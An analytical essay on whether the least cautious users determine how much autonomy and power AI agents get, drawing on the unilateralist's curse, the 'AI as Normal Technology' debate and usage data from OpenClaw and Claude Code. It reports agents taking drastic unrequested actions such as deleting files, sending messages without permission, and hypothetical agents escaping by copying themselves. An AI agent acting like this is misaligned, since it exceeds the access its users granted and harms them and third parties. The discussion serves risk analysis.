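# Uneven caution in granting autonomy to AI: whether the boldest users set the level of AI power

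## Delegation as a limit on AI power, and the objection from the boldest user

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a payment card, so that it can take actions over many steps as well as answer questions. What an agent can do depends partly on the model and partly on the access people give it. Some optimists about AI therefore argue that a system, however able, has only the power people give it, and that people will hand over that power slowly, as the system earns their trust. Critics reply that some people are much less careful than others, and that the careless ones may matter more.

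Suppose a dishwasher breaks. The owner can ask a chatbot for advice, or connect the same model to an e-mail account, a calendar and a bank card and tell it to get the machine fixed. In the second case, the model works as an agent, and the owner is its principal, the person or organisation that gave it access and on whose behalf it acts. Autonomy is how much the agent may do without a person's approval. A careful owner lets the agent write to repair firms but requires approval for every booking and payment. A neighbour with the same model and the same dishwasher turns off all the approvals and goes on holiday.

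Often a company runs the model on its own servers, so it can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model). Anyone with the hardware can then run it, and no provider can switch it off. If the neighbour's agent runs on an open-weight model, the only remaining limits are those set by the neighbour, the bank and the repair firms.

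### Why people might hand over power slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest version of the optimistic argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects to be large but to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" focuses on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. It argues that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale across species and is the wrong quantity anyway. Power also differs from capability, which is what a system can do when it has the means, and one can easily change without the other. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge.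 Similarly, the two dishwasher owners have equally capable agents, but the neighbour's has more power.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that growing capability may lead to growing power, which may in turn lead to a loss of human control. People could intervene at either step. In their view, those who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) tend to despair of keeping very capable systems away from power, so they work on alignment, the attempt to make sure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment is enough and want to prevent capability from turning into dangerous power in the first place. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, as they accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later wrote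 that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them just by improving its own design.

But why would people hold back? The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives two reasons, one about trust and one about money.

People won't trust a system with consequential tasks until it has proved itself in small ones. The authors imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. A machine with that flaw would never get to run a factory. They call this requirement "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

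Their evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individual people will behave, including criminal risk scores, and most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the model relied partly on diagnoses that physicians had already made. The example shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt such tools, but it also shows that some were not, because the hospitals that found the flaw were already using the tool on patients.

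Kapoor and Narayanan also make a commercial argument, that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as conservative, had the best safety results. The more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Where careless companies don't suffer commercially, Kapoor and Narayanan want regulation to penalise them. The commercial premise is the one that has aged worst. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

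Together, these reasons amount to a delegation check, the claim that AI power stays limited because people decide what to hand over, and hand it over only as a system earns their trust. This does not require a person to approve every action. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is rather sceptical of that arrangement, since the person either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor with a less safe product. The essay favours audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. It predicts that people will be constantly tempted to let AI do whole jobs from end to end, but that the risks will hold them back.

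That last expectation holds only for someone who bears the risk. The authors themselves explain past races to the bottom in garment factories, meatpacking and steamboats by saying that companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and they credit regulation with ending those races. They add that social media went worse than transport partly because it is so hard to trace a given harm to a given product. Someone running a downloaded model at home has no licence or public name to lose, as a robotaxi company like Cruise does, so the argument applies much less to them.

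### The objection: look at the most aggressive adopters

Members of the AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research, in the same month as the essay. Most of their disagreement is about how capable AI will become, but they also make a point about adoption that holds whatever one thinks about superintelligence. They say the essay looks only at the most conservative actors, when "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive."

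The group uses hospitals as its example. To install a sepsis predictor, a medical director has to sit through meetings, sign a contract worth millions, hire people to integrate the software and send the doctors to training. Even the boldest hospital has to go through these steps. A doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan for red flags without any of them, and the hospital may never hear about it. Scott Alexander, a member of the group and a physician in the San Francisco Bay Area, does this regularly, as do growing numbers of his colleagues. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

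The 76% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to come from a poll by the news outlet Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians, summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). The poll had a little over 100 respondents, all of them physicians who already used general-purpose language models, so the figure does not describe doctors in general.

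Narayanan and Kapoor also replied to the example of doctors in the September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. Much of doctors' other use of AI was mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. They argued that asking for a second opinion is sensible even if the model is unreliable, and that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation are all barriers to letting ChatGPT decide.

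Use has grown since then. The American Medical Association (2026) found that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, and that the average physician uses it for 2.3 purposes, up from 1.1. Fierce Healthcare (2026) reports that nearly 1,700 physicians responded and that 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care. These figures don't separate doctors who started using AI on their own from doctors whose employer bought the software, so the claim that adoption bypassed the institutions still relies heavily on Alexander's experience. The claim is believable, though, because doctors can use a chatbot without the hospital's help.

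The doctors mostly do not delegate. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a more recent Sermo survey in which physicians saw AI's best role as a clinical assistant, not a decision-maker. A doctor who consults a model still writes the prescription and is responsible for it. The line between consulting and delegating can blur, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion has handed over the decision without choosing to. But the example mainly shows that a capable tool is spreading fast among professionals, and it shows very little about autonomy.

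The AI Futures Project has a stronger case for the adopters it cares about most, which are the AI companies, the government and the military. Heavy regulation does not slow the AI companies, and they know how to use their own models and have an obvious motive to apply them to AI research. These adopters are bold in places and also very powerful, which makes them quite unlike the neighbour with the dishwasher. The 2025 essay explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis.

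The group also considers outside control useful while AI is near human level but expects it to fail beyond that, much as good passwords fail against a determined intelligence service. If that is right, limiting what people delegate would fail as a check on AI power even if everyone were careful, and differences in boldness would hardly matter. This is a separate dispute about AI capability, and a person can reject the group's view and still worry about a less cautious neighbour.

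The two camps disagree less about what people should do than their titles suggest. In a joint article for Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI should not autonomously control critical systems. But some people may not follow that advice.

### The agent that escapes from someone nobody was watching

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this difficulty. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they list reasons their optimism about accidents might be wrong. Competition might be unusually fierce, or a careless company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy is little comfort. A control failure by a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might also lead to catastrophe, for example if an agent escapes and copies itself. They class this last case as a misalignment risk and put off discussing it.

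They defer the objection to a discussion that does not quite fit it. That discussion relies on the paperclip robot and the idea that flawed systems fail their early tests, on existing institutional controls over consequential decisions, and on defences downstream of the model, in the systems an agent would have to get past. An inconspicuous deployer, more or less by definition, may skip the early tests and works outside the institutional controls, so protection in this case depends almost entirely on the downstream defences.

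Calling an agent's escape from a careless user "misalignment" also leaves out the person's part in it. In the essay's terms, a misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user, which puts the fault in the system. The escaped agent did do something its user did not intend, but a person gave it enough access to do it. And the label moves the case into the category the essay calls by far the most speculative, although giving software too much access is one of the most ordinary failures in computing.

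### Three different claims about bold users

"The most aggressive actors decide" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The objection can mean that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, which is what the AI Futures Project literally wrote. For this to be true, other people have to follow them, either because they see that it works or because falling behind would hurt them. This could be tested by repeating surveys over several years on what people let AI do and how often, and by checking whether cautious organisations loosen their rules after a bolder rival has gone first. The two camps disagree on what to measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor guide to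 importance, since a government official could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one sitting. (There was speculation in 2025 that something like this had happened; the US government denied it.) Narayanan and Kapoor still expect human and organisational change to set the speed, as they write with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

The phrase can also mean that the boldest users determine how bad the worst accident is. Averages don't help here, because even if 999 owners out of 1,000 keep their approvals on, the worst outcome may still come from the one who didn't, and it may come while overall adoption is slow. The relevant evidence is records of actual incidents, tests of how agents behave with wide access, and above all who gets hurt. If an agent empties the neighbour's own bank account, the neighbour learns to be more careful. If it breaks into the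 repair firm's computers to move up the queue, the harm falls on people who never agreed to any of it, so the neighbour has less incentive to be careful.

On the most ambitious reading, the boldest users set how much power AI has overall. This reading needs the most evidence, because people can hand over only what they have. The neighbour can give away a mailbox and a bank balance, but not the power grid. For bold users to set the total, their agents would have to gain money, access or copies of themselves beyond what their principals gave them, or there would have to be a great many such users, or the bold users would have to control a lot already. So it matters whether the powerful are also cautious. If the institutions that run hospitals, banks and grids are slow to delegate, the need for delegation can still limit AI power despite a good deal of carelessness elsewhere. The AI Futures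 Project, with its short list of key adopters, in effect assumes that these institutions will not be slow.

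## Why one bold user among many can decide the outcome

In a large enough group, someone will badly misjudge a risk even if everyone means well and is sensible on average, and sometimes one misjudgement is enough to cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The neighbour who turns off all the approvals and goes on holiday therefore need not be reckless or selfish.

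"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In a real case, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

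In the formal version, each of several people can take a step without the others' consent. The step has the same value to the group whoever takes it, but nobody knows that value. Each person estimates it independently and acts if the estimate is above zero. Everyone wants what is best for the group, and the estimates are too low as often as too high, so neither greed nor general optimism explains the bad result.

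Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose several firms bid for an oil field and each estimates how much oil it holds. The firm with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably overestimated and paid too much, even if the average of all the estimates is very accurate. In the same way, when any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens.

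### How the risk grows with the number of users

Suppose letting agents act without approval in some setting has a true value of −1 for everyone combined, so it would be better if nobody did it. Each user's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates are within 1 of the true value. A user grants the autonomy if their estimate is above 0. Each user has about a 16% chance of making this mistake, because it requires overestimating the value by more than 1.

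If each user independently makes the mistake with probability p, all n users avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one makes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.159, the probability that at least one user makes the mistake is 58% with five users and 82% with ten.

| Number of users | Chance that at least one acts, true value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
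| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

At a true value of −3, a single user gets it wrong about once in 740 times, but a group of 1,000 such users will probably include at least one who does. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that the chance of at least one such error approaches certainty as the group grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be. The figures for −3 are only a rough guide, because they depend on how rare very large errors are. If such errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, a much smaller group will probably include a user who makes one.

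Users could correct for this by acting only on higher estimates. For ten users together to be as safe as one, each can have only a 1.7% chance of acting, which means a threshold of about 1.12. The threshold rises to about 2.6 with 1,000 users and about 4.1 with a million. These figures assume a step whose true value is −1, but users don't know the true value, so Bostrom and colleagues average over good and bad steps. If true values are spread around zero as widely as the errors are, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

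In their model, the group loses little from this caution. If a step is truly worth +1, about 45% of users will still have an estimate above 1.12, so at least one of ten almost certainly acts, and everyone benefits. Autonomy for AI agents is different, because most of the benefit goes to the user who grants it. When a neighbour's agent gets a dishwasher repaired, the careful owner's dishwasher is still broken. With the higher bar, 55% of users would give up something worthwhile, compared with 16% if they trusted their own estimates. Users who are cautious for the sake of the group therefore give up more than the original model suggests.

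### When everyone uses the same software

The formula assumes that users make their mistakes independently. But people who run the same program see the same default settings and instructions, so they tend to err in the same direction. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) contains a simple model of this, in which each error is √ρ·W + √(1−ρ)·ε, where W is the shared part, ε is the private part, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors. For ten users and a true value of −1, the chance that at least one acts is 82% with no correlation, 54% at a correlation of 0.5, 30% at 0.9, and 16% at 1, when the ten users are in effect a single decision-maker.

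Correlation makes failures rarer but bigger. On average, 1.6 of the ten users act, however correlated their errors are. A typical failure involves about two users if their errors are independent and all ten if they are perfectly correlated. Shared software is therefore an improvement when one user's mistake does all the damage. If the damage instead grows with the number of users who act, shared software leaves the average harm unchanged but makes the worst failures more harmful.

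Default settings make users' choices even more alike than a shared error does, because many users never form their own estimate and whoever chose the default has decided for them. If the default is cautious, the risk comes from the users who change it.

Asking a chatbot whether a setting is safe may not make users' judgments much more independent. *The Oracle’s Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Advice about permissions may be different from forecasting, but a user who consults three companies' models could be getting little more than one opinion.

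### Who bears the harm

How much the boldest user matters depends on how individual choices combine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, study three possibilities. The result may depend on everyone's total contribution, as with money for a public park. It may depend on the weakest link, as when each farmer on a low island maintains a stretch of the dyke and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Or it may depend on the best shot, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

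AI agents can produce all three situations. If a thousand agents pester repair firms with automated calls, the total nuisance is the sum of what each one causes, and one bold owner adds about a thousandth of it. If an agent copies itself from machine to machine, everyone depends on the precautions of the weakest link, the least careful owner. If researchers are looking for a way to stop that agent, the outcome depends on the best shot, since one of them may find a fix that everyone can install.

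The curse is a serious problem in the weakest-link case. Software that copies itself, for example, can harm people who never used an agent. By the same arithmetic as before, at least one of 1,000 bold users will probably have an agent delete their inbox, but everyone else will still have their mail.

In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free-riding (leaving the effort to others) in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. It is mildly encouraging that people seem to make an effort when everyone depends on the lowest contribution. But the players moved in turn, whereas the neighbour can't see how a million strangers have configured their agents and has little reason to think that one more careful user will raise the minimum.

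A bold user may also not care about harm to others. The unilateralist's curse assumes shared goals, but many harms from agents would be externalities, meaning that they fall on people other than the one who made the choice. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, models a case where countries want different things. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet is so cheap that one country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. If the others can't undo it, the whole world gets the amount preferred by the country that wants the most, which Weitzman calls the "free driver", and every country that wanted less gets too much. If the others can easily undo it, there is no settled outcome.

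Reversibility matters for agents too. The neighbour can block the card by calling the bank, but can't shut down software already running on other people's machines.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the strongest version of this claim, that one person who releases a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. It mentions ChaosGPT, an early agent that achieved nothing when someone instructed it to cause harm. Agents are far more capable now, so that failure is weak evidence about what one could do today. But the claim still holds only if an agent can gain much more power than its user gave it.

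Under competitive pressure, people grant autonomy because they fear falling behind. This is a different mechanism from the curse, although *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the curse's name for a race between AI developers.

### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. It says that people who could act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three versions, which differ in what people have to do.

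In collective deliberation, people share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. The scientist with the airborne virus would hear the colleagues out and might reconsider. The authors see several limits to this. Talking takes time, the participants may not be able to identify one another, and people often still disagree after a full briefing. When the information is dangerous, sharing the details may itself cause the harm.

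Meta-rationality requires no communication. Each person reasons that their choice matters only if everybody else has decided to hold back. If so, the others have probably all reached a less favourable view, which means this person is probably too optimistic and should lower their own estimate. Sensible bidders for an oil field reason the same way when they bid less than they think it is worth.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes what happens if everyone reasons this way and always holds back. The others' restraint no longer reveals what they think, so each person has reason to trust their own judgement again, and the reasoning starts over. The solution is for people who favour the step to take it only some of the time, at random. In the post's example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly, and good and bad steps are equally likely and equally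 important. Those who favour the step should then take it about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, a harmful step still goes ahead in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression and under 2% if the group takes a majority vote.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people would manage such calculations. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on decisions of this kind, some with elected policymakers. According to *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems, there is evidence that people in fields from medicine and law to AI research reason in ways that let the curse occur.

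Under moral deference, people keep their own opinions but don't act on them unilaterally. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work in principle, because one person's errors are no more likely to favour action than inaction. More realistically, people could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. A large group of microbiologists in the United States did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). The pause held until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

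A majority vote works because an extreme opinion counts for no more than a moderate one. It works less well if the voters share their mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* considers AI voters that are each right 80% of the time, with error correlations like those measured between different families of open-weight models. Even with infinitely many of these voters, a majority vote would be wrong between 21% and 90% as often as a single voter.

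Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem either, because the most pessimistic person would then decide. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Weitzman proposes an intermediate rule for geoengineering, under which increasing it would require three quarters of the votes but reducing it only one quarter. In Weitzman's model, this is the best rule if doing too much is three times as bad as doing too little. Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, because it requires countries to accept a binding international vote.

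### The case for acting alone

Many admired historical figures acted without their peers' approval. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, names Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among others, and argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. Societies already have many ways to discourage dissent, from prison to withheld promotions.

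Bostrom and colleagues grant part of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have made things better. They were blunter in the 2013 version, where they admitted that the principle seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. In the published version they dropped Galileo but kept Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably would not have.

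The authors suggest in reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, which is plausible but hard to check. They also suggest that past societies were too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, removing the curse today helps only where that deference has faded. In 2013 they added that humanity may have been lucky because it in effect made one large bet on science that paid off, but luck could explain away almost any historical record.

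Their better reply is that the outcome depends on who gets a vote. A vote among officials with security clearance would have stopped Ellsberg, but a vote that included the public might not have. A commenter on the post adds that the officials who kept quiet were not all serving the common good, so the case doesn't meet the assumptions of the curse. For AI agents, widening the vote favours caution, because the people affected by the neighbour's agent include the repair firm and its other customers, who might well vote against letting it run unsupervised.

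Still, bold users can be useful to everyone else. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that acting alone can be good on balance when the damage is small and easy to reverse, or when the person who acts bears the harm and everybody shares the benefits. For example, someone who loses an inbox to an agent and publishes an account of what went wrong helps other users. There is little reason to apply the principle of conformity to such risks.

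Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such dangers. Most new businesses fail, yet it is good that people start them. According to Armstrong, the curse needs special attention in three areas: rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong placed future AI in all three but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

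Armstrong's advice that large technology companies have more reason to worry about the curse than small ones fits less well now, because with open-weight models even a small user can create a problem that no regulator can undo. Armstrong reasoned that governments struggle to withdraw a product that is already popular but can more easily deal with a small company's product afterwards.

### Could millions of strangers follow the principle?

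The microbiologists of 1974 were a fairly small profession with shared conferences and journals. People who run AI agents at home have no such forums, and nobody has a list of them, so they can't deliberate together or be organised to vote. To correct their own estimates, they would have to recognise that they are in a situation where one bold user can decide the outcome, and guess how many others are in it too. With a million users, the correction would also require ignoring almost any amount of enthusiasm.

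Bostrom and colleagues claim only that the principle works if everyone follows it, and even near-universal compliance can achieve little. Suppose a step is worth −3, and 99.9% of a million users follow the principle so strictly that they never take it. If the remaining 1,000 trust their own estimates, the chance that at least one of them acts is still 74%. Compliance would have to reach 99.99% to bring that down to 13%. The real risk is probably higher, because the people who ignore the principle aren't a random sample. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that less reliable and less risk-averse people are more likely to act alone, and that they may also do it less competently.

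Deferring to existing institutions is easiest for users, since they can do it without having heard of the curse. Most people who leave a program on its default settings are already doing something like it. This moves the decision from millions of users to a much smaller number of software companies, but the curse can affect them too. If ten companies independently judge a permissive default whose true value is −1, the chance that at least one adopts it is again 82%, and all of that company's customers then get the default.

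Ten companies are much easier to deal with than a million strangers, though. A government can find them, regulate them and bring them together. The companies can also reduce their own errors. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that each have a 10% chance of misjudging a plan, which leaves only a 35% chance that all ten get it right. If they cut the error rate to 3% by looking for flaws in their own plans and asking outsiders to do the same, that chance would rise to 74%.

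None of this binds someone who downloads a model and writes their own settings, so the principle of conformity offers little protection against them.

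## How much autonomy different users grant

Much of the evidence on how people use agents dates from 2026, when OpenClaw became popular. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The user can choose a commercial model or an open-weight one that runs on the same machine.

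Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of installations visible from outside rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the project had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars work like bookmarks, so they show interest but not how many people run the software.

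An OpenClaw agent's access depends on what its user connects. With the right logins it can send e-mail, manage a calendar, edit files, run commands on the computer and fill in forms on websites. Users can also install skills, which are add-on packages that other people write. Any skill they load gets broad access to the system, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

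The agent also works without a new request from the user. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page describes a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The agent then checks the user's list of chores, if there is one, and decides whether anything needs attention. It does this day and night unless the user limits the hours.

### Cautious advice and permissive defaults

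OpenClaw's security documentation, as of May 2026, calls the software "both a product and an experiment" and warns that no setup is perfectly secure. It advises users to start with "the smallest access that still works" and to widen it as they gain confidence. This advice is close to the delegation check.

By default, OpenClaw's agent can run commands without asking for approval on a machine with one trusted user. The documentation calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself." Someone who installs the program and changes nothing has given up the approvals that a careful user would insist on. The same page offers a stricter configuration that blocks commands and most file access, but users have to find and apply it themselves. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, includes a sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code. The sandbox is off by default,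 according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could run any command in a working folder, without a sandbox. Its behaviour was judged safe in 58.9% of 34 tasks. It did well when instructions were explicit but failed every test in which they were vague. One vague instruction was to delete the large files slowing down a folder, without specifying which of them were backups. In these tests the agent guessed what the user wanted and took drastic steps, such as deleting files or overwriting settings, when it should have asked.

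The overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks likely to cause trouble and tested only one model, MiniMax M2.1. But they also note that risk builds up over repeated tasks, whatever the model. If an agent has a 5% chance of doing something unsafe in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe result in 50 tasks is over 92%. So a single user who leaves an agent running all day can create as much risk as many users who each give it one task.

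### What OpenClaw users connect, and when

Ma and colleagues published the largest study of these users in September 2026. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April that mentioned the software, and kept only first-person accounts. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled what mattered to the writer (such as privacy or low cost), which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts. A researcher also read a sample of 240 excerpts closely to see how people described their experience.

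In the excerpts about access, users decided at installation, rather than task by task, which files, passwords and networks the agent could reach. One put it on a rented server so that it couldn't see any personal files. When these users wrote about risk, they usually meant the access they had granted, not harm they had suffered. Granting access at installation is awkward for the delegation check, because the agent has not yet done anything to earn its user's trust.

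In other excerpts from the same study, some users extended the agent's reach after installation, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Ma and colleagues summarise this as reach that users "widened rather than took back". So users seem to set the agent's reach between tasks, starting at installation, and the changes they describe mostly extend it.

Failures made people more careful in one sense. Users whose agents kept failing rarely stopped using them. They typically switched to another model or gave the agent less ambitious work, which left it with the same passwords.

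Under 3% of the posts were about approval steps or other points where a person can intervene, while 13% were about the agent's resource use and its cost. One person was annoyed that the timer alone triggered 48 paid checks a day. Users who discussed approvals disliked having to answer questions while the agent was working, and one asked how to stop a Mac Mini from requesting permission for things the user had already told it to do. Another user of the same software made nearly the opposite choice and kept a single rule, that nothing goes out without a human.

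Some users also grant more autonomy than they realise. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security reports about OpenClaw, found that access problems were the largest category, making up 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified. In one report, a user had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

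The Reddit study is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is. It counts posts, so one user may appear many times, and people who post about a new agent on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic than those who use it without posting. The finding about installation also depends on one researcher's reading of a small part of the sample.

### Installations open to the internet

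Internet scans give a rough count of OpenClaw installations carelessly left open to outside connections. The gateway, OpenClaw's control program, is supposed to accept connections only from the user's own machine. If it accepts them from anywhere, strangers can find it and try to get in.

Censys found 21,639 of these exposed installations on 31 January 2026. In February, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 after one day of scanning. The company's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). CyberDesserts used Censys data to count 63,070 on 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on how to classify agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 at about the same time.

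The last two figures differ by a factor of eight. The count of 63,070 is more reliable because it includes only machines that responded on the day of the scan. CyberDesserts reports a 53% fall since February and credits it partly to public warnings, but that comparison uses scans from two different companies. Censys's own counts nearly tripled between January and March, though its two searches were not identical. It's therefore hard to tell whether users became more careful.

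Estimates of the share of exposed installations with known security holes also vary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's figure as 63%, but the company's own article gives 35.4%. The figures may differ because SecurityScorecard updated its data every 15 minutes while the number of installations was growing fast.

Censys and OpenClaw's documentation both describe a cautious default, in which the gateway listens only locally unless someone changes it. Tens of thousands of installations ended up exposed anyway. One Reddit user in the study by Ma and colleagues blamed the default settings, but *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to mistakes with Docker (a tool for packaging software), to cloud servers and to deliberate choice.

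Most of the exposed installations that Censys found in January still required an access token, a kind of password. Exposure also doesn't measure autonomy, because an agent behind a firewall may have a bank card and an exposed one may have access to nothing. As CyberDesserts points out, closing the gateway to outsiders doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do.

Exposure matters mainly because an intruder who takes over an agent gets all the access its owner gave it. SecurityScorecard expects criminals to assemble hijacked installations into a botnet, a network of machines they can use to attack others. OpenClaw users' mistakes would then harm people who never installed it.

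### Approvals and unattended runs in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, the opposite of OpenClaw's default. Users can choose to approve all actions automatically instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share is over 40% by 750 sessions.

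Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, which the delegation check predicts. It also acknowledges that some users may just need time to set up the product the way they like it. Another possibility is that people still using Claude Code after 750 sessions were keener to begin with, and more hesitant users left.

Experienced users still monitor the agent. They interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). They have largely stopped approving actions in advance, and instead watch and step in. This may be reasonable in programming, where people can test the result before they use it, but it works less well when an agent answers someone's e-mail while they are asleep.

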